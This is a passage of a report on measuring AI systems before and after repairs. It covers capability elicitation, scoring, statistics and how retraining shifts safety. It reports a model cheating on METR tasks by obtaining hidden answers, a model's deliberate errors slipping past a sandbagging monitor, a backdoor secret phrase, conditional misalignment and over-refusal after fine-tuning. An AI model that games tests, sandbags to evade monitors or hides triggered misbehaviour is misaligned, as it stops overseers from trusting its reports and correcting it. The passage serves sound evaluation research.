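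OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used many fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which memory of published flaws cannot explain. But 20 flaws in one piece of software are a narrow sample, and the threshold concerns many different systems.

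OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the model. Astra first attacked the browser successfully after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without that check, OpenAI would have counted a success against a weaker browser than the one people use. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

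Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. These results do not contradict OpenAI's, because the targets differed and Irregular's test environment had no access to the public internet.

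Together, the tests give strong evidence that Astra can find new flaws and develop attacks without help. The evidence that it can do so across "many" well-protected systems is weaker, and outsiders cannot check the most important successes because OpenAI has withheld the targets' names and the details of the attacks. OpenAI had good reason to withhold them while the flaws might still be unfixed. Treating Astra as Critical was the safer decision because testing had probably understated what it could do.

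### When a model cheats

Testers who push a system towards its highest score also have to decide what counts as a success. This was unusually difficult for METR (2026) when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated often. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. For example, Sol obtained information about hidden tests and expected answers.

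METR was trying to estimate Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR estimated three different time horizons from the same runs of the same model, depending on how it treated attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

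Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheats has a weakness. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats skill at exploiting a test as skill at the task. Discarding such attempts left METR, in Sol's case, with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most useful. The higher estimates are also far longer than the tasks in the test.

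METR does not consider any of the three estimates reliable. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. This is reasonable, but the trend would be a poor guide if Sol departed from it. The other results also came from OpenAI, which had the right to review METR's account before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

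The choice of scoring can reverse the apparent effect of a repair. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 10. Retraining stops the cheating, and the agent then solves 20 of those 30 tasks honestly and fails the other 10. Its score falls from 90 to 80 if cheating counts as success, but rises from 60 to 80 if cheating counts as failure.

| How testers treat cheating | Score before repair | Score after repair |
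|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 60% | 80% |
| Count it as success | 90% | 80% |
| Discard the attempt | 86% | 80% |

The agent seems to have improved under the first scoring method and declined under the other two. It may have been able to solve the 20 tasks all along. Testers should report all three scores, then close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts influences how often models cheat.

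### When training is unfinished

If a developer pauses a training run halfway through, testers can elicit only the abilities the model has so far. It may also be harder to test than a finished model, because the developer may not yet have trained it to follow instructions or use tools. Testers may need to fine-tune a copy for those skills before they can learn much about its other abilities.

Testers who fit a scaling curve to several checkpoints should use the same tasks and the same elicitation effort for each one. Otherwise, a better harness could look like progress in training. METR's template suggests a second curve of performance against elicitation effort. If that curve is still rising steeply, the forecast probably starts too low.

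Pass-or-fail tests can make growth in capability look more sudden than it is. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent per attempt between two checkpoints. With ten attempts at each checkpoint, testers will most likely see no successes either time. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10 to 87 per cent. Tests that give credit for intermediate steps, as ExploitBench does, can show progress before the model completes the whole task.

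Under METR's template, a developer must write a safety case before it trains its leading model further, and an outside organisation must approve it. A safety case is a structured argument, based on test results, forecasts and transcripts, that the next stage will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. The developer repeats the full evaluation whenever a model has used at least four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) as the last one tested. It also repeats the evaluation at least every six months, because better prompts, tools and harnesses can make a model more capable without more computing power.

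The template also calls for a safety margin but does not specify its size. A developer could base the margin on earlier stages of training. Suppose it wants to add protections before a model scores 50 on a hacking test, and each fourfold increase in compute has so far added between 6 and 12 points. If the latest checkpoint scores 38 or more, the next fourfold increase could bring it to 50, so the developer should add the protections before continuing training. This margin would be too small if the next increase added more than 12 points.

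METR has made at least one forecast of this kind that held up. After evaluating GPT-5, it concluded that further small steps in developing similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating out of control. METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which was in line with the trend. But METR relied on there being no important changes to the model's design, its training incentives or what it could do with its tools, and repairs often change these things. A developer that alters the rewards during a pause should not assume that the old trend still applies, and should test early checkpoints from the new run before relying on another forecast.

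## What should be measured and recorded before anything is changed?

A baseline needs a set of scores and a record complete enough to reproduce them. A repair may take weeks, and different people may test the result. The work of bringing out the faulty system's abilities is wasted if nobody can repeat it on the repaired system.

### What to save

The best baseline is one that testers can rerun alongside the repaired system on the same machines. Stored scores are a fallback, because results drift even when the model does not change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how fine-tuning changed the behaviour of two small open models. Readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers.

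| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the unrepaired checkpoint | Testers cannot rerun the old system or give it a test that nobody thought of at the time |
| System prompt and task instructions | New wording may suppress the fault, and the repair gets the credit |
| Harness version, permissions, and limits on time and tokens | A better harness looks like a more capable model, and a tighter limit looks like lost ability |
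| Tool environment, including files, accounts, outside services and other agents | The conditions that set off the fault no longer exist |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Testers compare two ways of running a model instead of two models |
| Graders, with their versions and instructions | A stricter grader makes an unchanged system look worse |
| Full transcripts | Nobody can rescore old runs or check them for cheating |
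| Which safeguards were on | A fall in harmful actions could come from the model or from a filter |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, gives a similar list in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It asks evaluators to record the exact version of the test code, keep the grader's logs as well as the model's, and note which company hosted the model, because hosts may run the same weights at lower numerical precision or let the model read less text at once. The guidance mainly covers question-answering tests, so a developer repairing an agent will have to record more about its tools.

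The harness version should be recorded because changing the harness can greatly change a model's score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks of fixing reported problems in real software. Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of the tasks in a minimal harness and 34.9 per cent in another. A developer that switched harnesses during a repair could mistake that difference for a collapse in ability. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Astra scored 63 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a more powerful one.

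Sampling settings also affect scores. Temperature, for example, controls how random a model's choice of words is. Another of the coding models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4 per cent of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4 per cent at 0, in the same harness. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, unless the lower setting is the one testers want to study, because it changes the behaviour they are measuring.

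To preserve the tool environment, testers can save copies of the files and record each tool's replies. But a repaired agent may take steps that the original never took, for which there are no recorded replies. OpenAI deals with this by having a second language model imitate the tools, using a snapshot of the code and the recorded replies. The imitation can contain inconsistencies that let the agent recognize it is in a test.

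Graders are often language models, and they make mistakes. Kaplan points out that a grader's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. That is a good reason to freeze the grader, but a repair can change what a failure looks like. An agent that used to ignore a restriction openly might start to describe the same action as permitted, and a grader that caught the violation before the repair might miss it afterward. People should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions from both before and after the repair.

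### Which tests to run

Testers should begin by reproducing the fault and measuring how often it occurs. If the unrepaired system fails in 10 per cent of runs, it has only about a 4 per cent chance of getting through 30 runs without a failure, so 30 clean runs after the repair would be good evidence that something has changed. If the original rate is 1 per cent, the unrepaired system would get through 30 runs about 74 per cent of the time, and the same result would show very little. If testers cannot reproduce the fault before the repair, its absence afterwards is no evidence that the repair worked.

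It helps to find conditions that provoke the fault often. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. If a test makes an unsafe model misbehave 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time, one clean run provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean runs of a test that the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 runs and the safe one once in 2,000. A test that provokes the fault often therefore shows in few runs whether the repair worked under those conditions. It does not show how often the fault would appear in ordinary use, so testers need a second measurement under the planned conditions of use.

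Testers should next vary the situation, changing the task, the tools or the wording while keeping whatever seems to have caused the failure. If an agent posted its results in a forbidden place because the task materials told it to, a variant might put that instruction in an email instead. Variants show how far the fault extends and make it harder for a narrow repair to pass the tests. OpenAI has "auditor" agents that alter tasks and environments, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI then checks the failures they find and turns some into fixed tests.

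The baseline should also cover abilities that have nothing to do with the fault. For example, training an agent to respect restrictions could make it stop and ask for permissions it already has. Testers can look for this with ordinary long tasks. They should record how consistently the agent succeeds as well as how often, because a repair could make it less dependable without changing its average success rate. In the harness where it did better, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5 per cent on all five attempts.

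Testers should keep the scores for different kinds of behaviour separate. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and tested seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score did not change, although the scores for two of the seven clearly did. Having many separate scores makes false alarms more likely. Even if nothing has changed, about two of every 40 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level will look like real changes. Testers should therefore repeat any surprising result with new runs before acting on it.

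Evaluators should run every test of the fault both with safeguards on and with them off, in an environment that can contain the system. Suppose the unrepaired agent attempts a forbidden action in 200 of 1,000 runs and a monitor stops 180 of them, so 20 get through. After the repair, the agent makes 40 attempts and the monitor stops 20, so 20 still get through. A test with the monitor on would show no improvement, although the agent makes far fewer attempts and the monitor now misses half of them.

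If operators can switch a system's reasoning off, it should also be tested both with reasoning and without it. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures of good and harmful medical advice, then tested whether each copy would decline resources or influence it did not need. With reasoning on, a copy whose training data was three-quarters harmful did about as well as one trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. Kaplan tested one small model and induced its fault on purpose, so larger models may behave differently. But a second set of runs is little work compared with the risk of returning a system to customers who may turn its reasoning off.

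### Splitting the tests before the repair begins

Engineers need examples of a fault to fix it, but a good result on an example they worked from shows only that they fixed that example. The developer should therefore split the tests derived from incidents as soon as it has written them, giving one part to the repair team and keeping the other from everyone and everything involved in the repair. Delay makes this harder, because people read the transcripts, quote them in reports and copy them into training data.

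Testers should keep all versions of a scenario together, either in the repair team's tests or in the held-out tests. If they split six versions of the same scenario between the two sets, the repair team will have seen near copies of the held-out tests. Testers should assign scenarios at random within each type of failure, so that one set does not get all the difficult ones. They then run the unrepaired system on both sets and give the repair team only the results from its own.

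For people tuning prompts, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, using 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the final evaluation. It adds that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages. This is important for repairs because incidents seldom supply many scenarios. If a developer has 60 scenarios and holds out 20 per cent, it keeps 12. Even if the repaired system passes all 12, it could still fail in up to about a fifth of similar scenarios. If the developer holds out 30 and the system passes them all, that upper limit falls to about 10 per cent. The developer should decide how strong a claim it wants to make and size the held-out set accordingly.

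A single incident cannot be divided this way, and everyone working on the repair will know about it, so the held-out tests have to be new scenarios with the same underlying cause, written by people outside the repair team. An independent organisation could also hold the tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a public scheme of this kind, which scores models on unseen data and will start with models that handle both images and text.

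### How many runs are enough

As with repeated attempts at a task, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of a failure in each run. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for how common a side effect could still be when no patient in a small medical trial has suffered it. The same formula works for failures in AI systems. With 95 per cent confidence, testers can rule out failure rates above about 6 per cent after 50 clean runs, about 1 per cent after 300, and 0.1 per cent after about 3,000.

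These limits assume that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial as well as how many patients they studied. If a grader catches only half of an agent's failures, the upper limit after 300 runs with no detected failures is about 2 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

A reported failure rate of 0 per cent is hard to interpret without the number of runs. It could mean no failures in 20 runs, or four in 1,000 rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at zero or near-zero results published by AI developers and found that some of the selected claims omitted the number of attempts. Others were based on repeated attempts at one task, which are not independent tests of a system's behaviour in general.

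This method cannot rule out very rare failures. Even 100,000 independent runs without a failure leave an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate, which could mean many failures a day in a widely used product. Kaur concludes that below some rate, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. For a repair, that evidence could include tests that provoke the fault more often, or a permission setting that makes the harmful action impossible.

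When the fault becomes less common but does not disappear, testers need an interval for the difference between two rates. Miller's formula for the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the result, comes to

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Suppose the original system fails in 20 of 200 runs and the repaired one in 8 of 200. The failure rate has fallen from 10 to 4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points. The standard error of that drop is about 2.5 points, so the 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, is about 1 to 11 points. The repair probably helped, but it may have helped very little.

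With only 50 runs before and 50 after, the same rates would mean 5 failures before and 2 after. The interval would then range from a worsening of about 4 points to an improvement of about 16, so testers could not conclude either that the failure rate changed or that it stayed the same.

Before they start, testers should calculate the smallest change that their comparison will detect 80 per cent of the time. This is about 2.8 standard errors, the definition Kaplan uses, or about 7 percentage points in the example with 200 runs on each side. A real drop from 10 to 4 per cent would go undetected about a third of the time, and testers would need about 280 runs on each side to detect it 80 per cent of the time. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many runs.

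### Paired comparisons and clustered tasks

Testers should run the same tasks before and after a repair, for example by giving the agent the same 200 tasks each time, and compare the results task by task. This makes the comparison more precise because it removes much of the variation caused by some tasks being hard for any version of the agent.

| | Repaired agent succeeds | Repaired agent fails |
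|---|---|---|
| **Original agent succeeds** | 104 | 18 |
| **Original agent fails** | 6 | 72 |

The agent's success rate fell from 61 to 55 per cent after the repair. From those two percentages alone, an evaluator would calculate an interval from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 4, and might decide that the repair did no damage. The paired analysis uses the 24 tasks on which the original and repaired agents differed. The repaired agent did worse on 18 of them and better on 6, which gives an interval for the loss of about 1 to 11 points. The original agent's result on each task is therefore worth saving, because the paired analysis can't be done from the average alone.

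Attempting each task several times reduces the noise further. In one of Miller's examples, where task difficulty is evenly spread, two attempts per task instead of one cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of tasks also introduces uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons the randomness of the answers usually matters more than the choice of questions, so extra attempts are worthwhile when new scenarios are hard to write.

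Extra attempts are not new scenarios, however. Suppose testers run 10 scenarios 30 times each and see no failures. If the runs were independent, the upper limit would be 1 per cent. If whether the agent fails depends entirely on the scenario, testers really have 10 observations, and the limit is about 26 per cent. The truth usually lies between the two. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, statisticians approximate the effective number of runs as

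n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the 300 runs to about 77 and raises the limit to roughly 4 per cent.

Tasks that share a source, such as several questions about one document or several faults in one piece of software, are clustered in the same way. Miller found that accounting for clusters roughly tripled the standard error on one popular reading test. A developer that ignored clustering could report an improvement as precise when it was mostly chance. Paired comparisons need the same correction, with the scenario as the unit of analysis.

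### How large the noise is

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents' results vary when nothing has changed. They ran each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times on a 500-task benchmark, producing 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6 percentage points. Results varied even at temperature 0, because the software that runs a model can still calculate slightly different values each time. Identical runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the agent's text and then followed different strategies. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the group's calculations imply that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the full benchmark, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

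Retraining adds another source of variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmless instructions and saved 150 checkpoints. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance events such as the order of the examples. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 per cent depending on the seed, though some of that gap came from randomness in the answers. Scores also varied when the same checkpoint was tested repeatedly, generally more after fine-tuning than before.

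Suppose a developer retrains a model and its rate of harmful answers falls by 9 points. Enough evaluation runs can show that the new checkpoint is safer than the old one, but not that the new training data made it safer, since retraining with another seed might have produced a much smaller fall. This may not matter if the developer only intends to release that checkpoint, but a developer who wants to apply the same repair to other models should repeat the retraining with several seeds. The models that Fraser and colleagues tested had roughly 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and the size of the effect may be different in leading models.

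Leading developers have the same problem with published scores. In September 2026, OpenAI changed several results for Astra and other models within about a day of announcing Astra. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points" depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run. Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench rose from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, and OpenAI said it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. A baseline record would have made it obvious that this change came from a different setting rather than from chance.

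A developer can measure the noise in its evaluation by running the baseline twice, which Kaplan calls a null test. Both sets of results come from the same system, so any difference between them is noise, and a repair has to produce a larger difference to count as a change. Kaplan also scored 600 answers a second time and got the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. In his comparisons, the models' randomness contributed far more noise than the grader did, so adding scenarios would have helped more than improving the grader.

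### Writing down the conditions for resuming

Before starting the repair, the developer should decide what result would justify resuming operation. By the time the repair is finished, people will have spent weeks on it, customers may be waiting, and almost any result will contain something encouraging. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes that evaluators register their goals, methods and analysis in advance, as researchers do for clinical trials. Evaluators may depart from the plan if they document what they changed and why. A developer could still choose an easy test, but outsiders would be able to see that it had.

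A useful criterion sets a tolerance and compares it with the upper limit on the failure rate, not with the number of failures. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a test in which an automated evaluator wrongly accepted none of 20 components, which left an upper limit of 13.9 per cent. This was below the 20 per cent tolerance the researchers had set beforehand, so the evaluator passed. Counting the same results as 54 smaller units would have lowered the limit to 5.4 per cent, but the researchers treated that figure as descriptive only. Choosing the unit of analysis in advance removes the temptation to pick whichever unit gives the lower limit.

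For the agent that posted results in the wrong place, a developer might require an upper limit below 1 per cent on the rate of this error in held-out scenarios, with the monitor switched off. It might also require the interval for the change in ordinary task success to exclude a loss of more than 5 points. The second condition is stricter than finding no significant loss, which a developer could achieve by running too few tests. The developer should also record in the plan who the graders are and how testers will treat cheating and broken runs.

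A criterion can also be too strict. If the repaired agent's true failure rate is 0.2 per cent, well within the tolerance, it has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure in about 475 independent runs supports the same 1 per cent limit, and this agent would pass about 75 per cent of the time. The developer has to choose one plan before the runs begin. If it plans 300 runs, sees one failure and then adds 175 more, the stated confidence no longer holds.

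The same problem arises when a developer tries one repair after another. Suppose ten repairs all leave the failure rate just above the tolerance, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence from later ones, and the developer should keep some held-out scenarios in reserve.

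## What do earlier results still show after retraining?

Retraining produces new weights, which the developer's earlier tests did not cover. Repeating every test is expensive, so developers need to know which results they can still use. If a model succeeded at a dangerous task before retraining, the developer should usually assume that the retrained model can do it too. If the model failed at the task, or the test measured how often it misbehaved, the developer should run the test again.

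### Why a result belongs to one checkpoint and one harness

A test result applies to the weights, harness and tasks that were tested. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without exceeding its permissions, so its failure rate is probably no higher than about 1 per cent. The developer then retrains it to write clearer reports. The new agent's failure rate could be as high as 1 per cent plus any increase from the retraining, and the 300 runs don't measure that increase. If the developer can rule out only increases of more than 20 percentage points, the upper limit for the new agent is 21 per cent, which is too high to be of much use.

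To apply an earlier result to the repaired system, the developer needs a reason to believe that the repair did not affect whatever produced that result. The best reason is that the repair did not change the part that was tested. For example, a new filter on an agent's outputs does not change the weights, so tests of the model without filters still apply. A weaker reason is that the repair was small and the agent had passed by a wide margin. This reason holds only if small changes to a model have small effects on its behaviour, and fine-tuning experiments show that they often don't.

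The earlier results remain valid for the old checkpoint. A developer that abandons a repair and restores the original weights can use those results again, as long as the harness and the outside services have not changed.

### "Can" lasts longer than "cannot"

When a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, testers know it has the ability. Retraining may teach the model to decline such tasks, or make the ability harder to elicit, without removing it. In Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, a single good demonstration often restored most of a hidden ability. The developer should assume the ability remains until a copy of the retrained model fails the task under the same elicitation, including fine-tuning.

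An earlier failure is weaker evidence than an earlier success, because better elicitation might have changed the result. Retraining can also add a skill, or expose an existing one by weakening refusals. A developer may remove a safeguard it needs if it wrongly presumes that a dangerous ability is absent, whereas wrongly presuming that the ability has survived leaves an unnecessary safeguard in place.

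The presumption is a cautious rule for dangerous abilities, but retraining can make a model less capable. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared publicly available variants of two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with the originals. Every variant scored lower on general knowledge and reasoning. The fine-tuned variants lost about 9 points on average in both families, and one coding model lost 17. The tests did not try to recover these abilities through further training, so some may still have been present but harder to reach. Even so, a customer who relied on them would be worse off. The developer should therefore retest useful abilities after retraining instead of relying on earlier results.

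In the table, "retest" means that the developer needs new evidence before it relies on the claim.

| Repair | It can do something dangerous | It cannot do it | How often it misbehaves | Safeguards stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Presume it still can | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| Unlearning | Presume it still can until a copy fails after further training | Retest | Retest | Retest |
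| New system prompt | Holds | Holds if testers had already tried strong prompts | Retest | Retest |
| More tools, permissions or running time | Holds | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| Fewer tools or permissions | Holds for the model; retest the system | Holds | Retest | Retest |
| New filter or monitor | Holds for the model; retest the system | Holds | Holds with the filter or monitor off | Retest |

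Rates of misbehaviour need to be measured again after almost every repair, because the repair can raise or lower them. Even a new monitor can change them, since an agent whose first attempt is blocked may try another route. A rate measured without the monitor may therefore not hold for a whole session with it.

Safeguard results depend on the model as much as on the safeguard. In OpenAI's sandbagging tests, a monitor that worked well on GPT-5.6 Sol missed most of Astra's deliberate errors once researchers told both models to avoid detection. A retrained model usually differs less from the original than a successor does, but retraining can still change how the model describes what it is doing, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning relies on those descriptions.

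### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned both models on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After one pass through the Alpaca collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent, and Llama-2's from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. A second collection, Dolly, had a similar effect.

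The damage was consistently greater for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped, but not enough. With 500 such examples added to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful answers 19.7 per cent of the time, and with 1,000 it did so 22.1 per cent of the time.

Later work found that refusals can also become more common. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English prompts and answers into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small open models on the English and translated versions. They tested 357 models, counting repeats with different seeds and settings. They gave each model 440 harmful requests in English and, if it had been trained in another language, the same requests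 in that language.

Gemma-3-1B originally complied with 30 per cent of the harmful requests in English. After training, it complied with 66 per cent if the training data was in English and 77 per cent if it was in Hindi. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance fell from 83 per cent to 70 per cent after training on English data and to 37 per cent after training on Hindi data. Part of that fall was probably not a gain in safety, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests.

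Tests in one language could miss the change. Training Gemma-3-4B in languages other than English generally made it refuse more harmful requests in English, but the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model. A developer that repaired the model with Portuguese data and repeated only its English safety tests would have concluded that the repair had done no harm.

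Scores on a general knowledge test were not a reliable warning of increased compliance with harmful requests either, since compliance rose in some models whose scores improved and in others whose scores fell. The main experiments covered models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and the larger ones generally changed less, so leading models may also change less. The researchers also used a fairly aggressive training setting, but a gentler one still raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English from 30 to 44 per cent.

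Those researchers trained every model themselves, but Han and Takahashi studied published models that other people had fine-tuned for purposes such as programming and calling software functions. They scored each model on how well it resisted harmful requests, how well it resisted requests for hacking help, how readily it answered harmless requests and how capable it was.

The Llama variants scored an average of 4.9 points lower than the original at resisting harmful requests. That average includes the Llama model from before it was trained to follow instructions, which is not a fine-tuned version of the original. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and much of that comes from a single variant that lost 14. The Qwen variants showed no average loss of safety, but they scored 20 points lower on average at answering harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B-FC looked 18 points safer than the original,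 but its score for answering harmless requests dropped by 30. A developer that measured only refusals of harmful requests would have considered this a successful repair.

The sample is small and not random, and it includes some models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals or trained on harmful data. It is still useful evidence that the direction of the change depends on both the original model and the new training.

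Han and Takahashi also tried repairing the variants without retraining them. They identified a pattern in the original model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, turned it into a small adjustment to the weights, and applied that to every variant in the family. In the Llama family, this improved resistance to harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than the variants had lost, with little effect on harmless requests or general ability. The Qwen variants also became safer, but unnecessary refusals and loss of ability increased more than in the Llama family. So even an identical repair has to be tested on each checkpoint. The tests used standard prompts, and the researchers do not claim that the repair would withstand attacks adapted to it.

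### Why a small change is not a safe change

A repair that barely alters a model's internal activity may still change its behaviour, so a small internal change may not justify skipping tests. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each model's internal boundary between harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, training in English moved the boundary furthest, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original behaviour. Training in other languages moved it less but could change the model's refusals more. Han and Takahashi similarly found models whose internal direction for refusal had hardly turned but whose scores had dropped sharply.

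Rehearsing the retraining may be more informative. Testers can fine-tune a few copies of the unrepaired model on harmless material and measure how much the results they care about change. If the rate of harmful answers stays within 2 percentage points across several rehearsals, the developer has some reason to expect a modest change from the real repair. If it jumps by 20, the old result will be very weak evidence about the repaired model. The rehearsal is only a guide, because the real repair uses different data and probably more of it.

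Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used this kind of test to compare ways of making a model safe. They gave one copy of SmolLM2-1.7B conventional safety training after its initial training. A second copy first learned from a model whose developers had built safety into its initial training, then received the same safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on school mathematics problems. The average success rate of attacks rose by 11.58 points in the first copy and by 5.00 in the second. Two models can therefore do equally well in a safety test but differ in how long the result will last.

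### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Testers already know to check for weakened refusals, but retraining can also change behaviour they may not think to check. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in models fine-tuned on material such as insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced it with risky financial advice. The paper reports that Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

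The researchers then tried to correct the model by shifting its internal activity towards honesty while it ran. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, well above its score before the bad training. But the model still gave misaligned answers 24.2 per cent of the time with one version and 20.8 per cent with the other. Testers who repeated only the honesty test would have thought the repaired model was better than the original.

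Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment varies a good deal from one test question to another. Internal activity in the original model, recorded as it read each question, partly predicted how well aligned the retrained model's answers would be. Testers could record the same activity in the saved checkpoint to decide which questions to repeat first. These predictions can't replace the retests, though, because they come from models given deliberately narrow training.

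Zhang and colleagues also compared how the training changed internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The two changes had moderate to high overlap, which may help explain why the effect spreads. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task just as well and stayed better aligned on everything else.

Some repairs for emergent misalignment hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common repairs: diluting the bad training data with good data, training the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a general habit. All three repairs lowered the overall rate of misalignment and could appear to succeed under standard tests.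 But when the prompt contained certain cues, the repaired models were as broadly misaligned as unrepaired ones.

Qi and colleagues had earlier produced a similar gap on purpose by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. The trained model gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of test requests without the phrase, not far above the original model's 1.8 per cent, but to 63.3 per cent of the same requests with the phrase added. The hidden problem in *Conditional misalignment* is more worrying for a developer making a repair, because nobody chose the cues that trigger it and they can be hard to predict.

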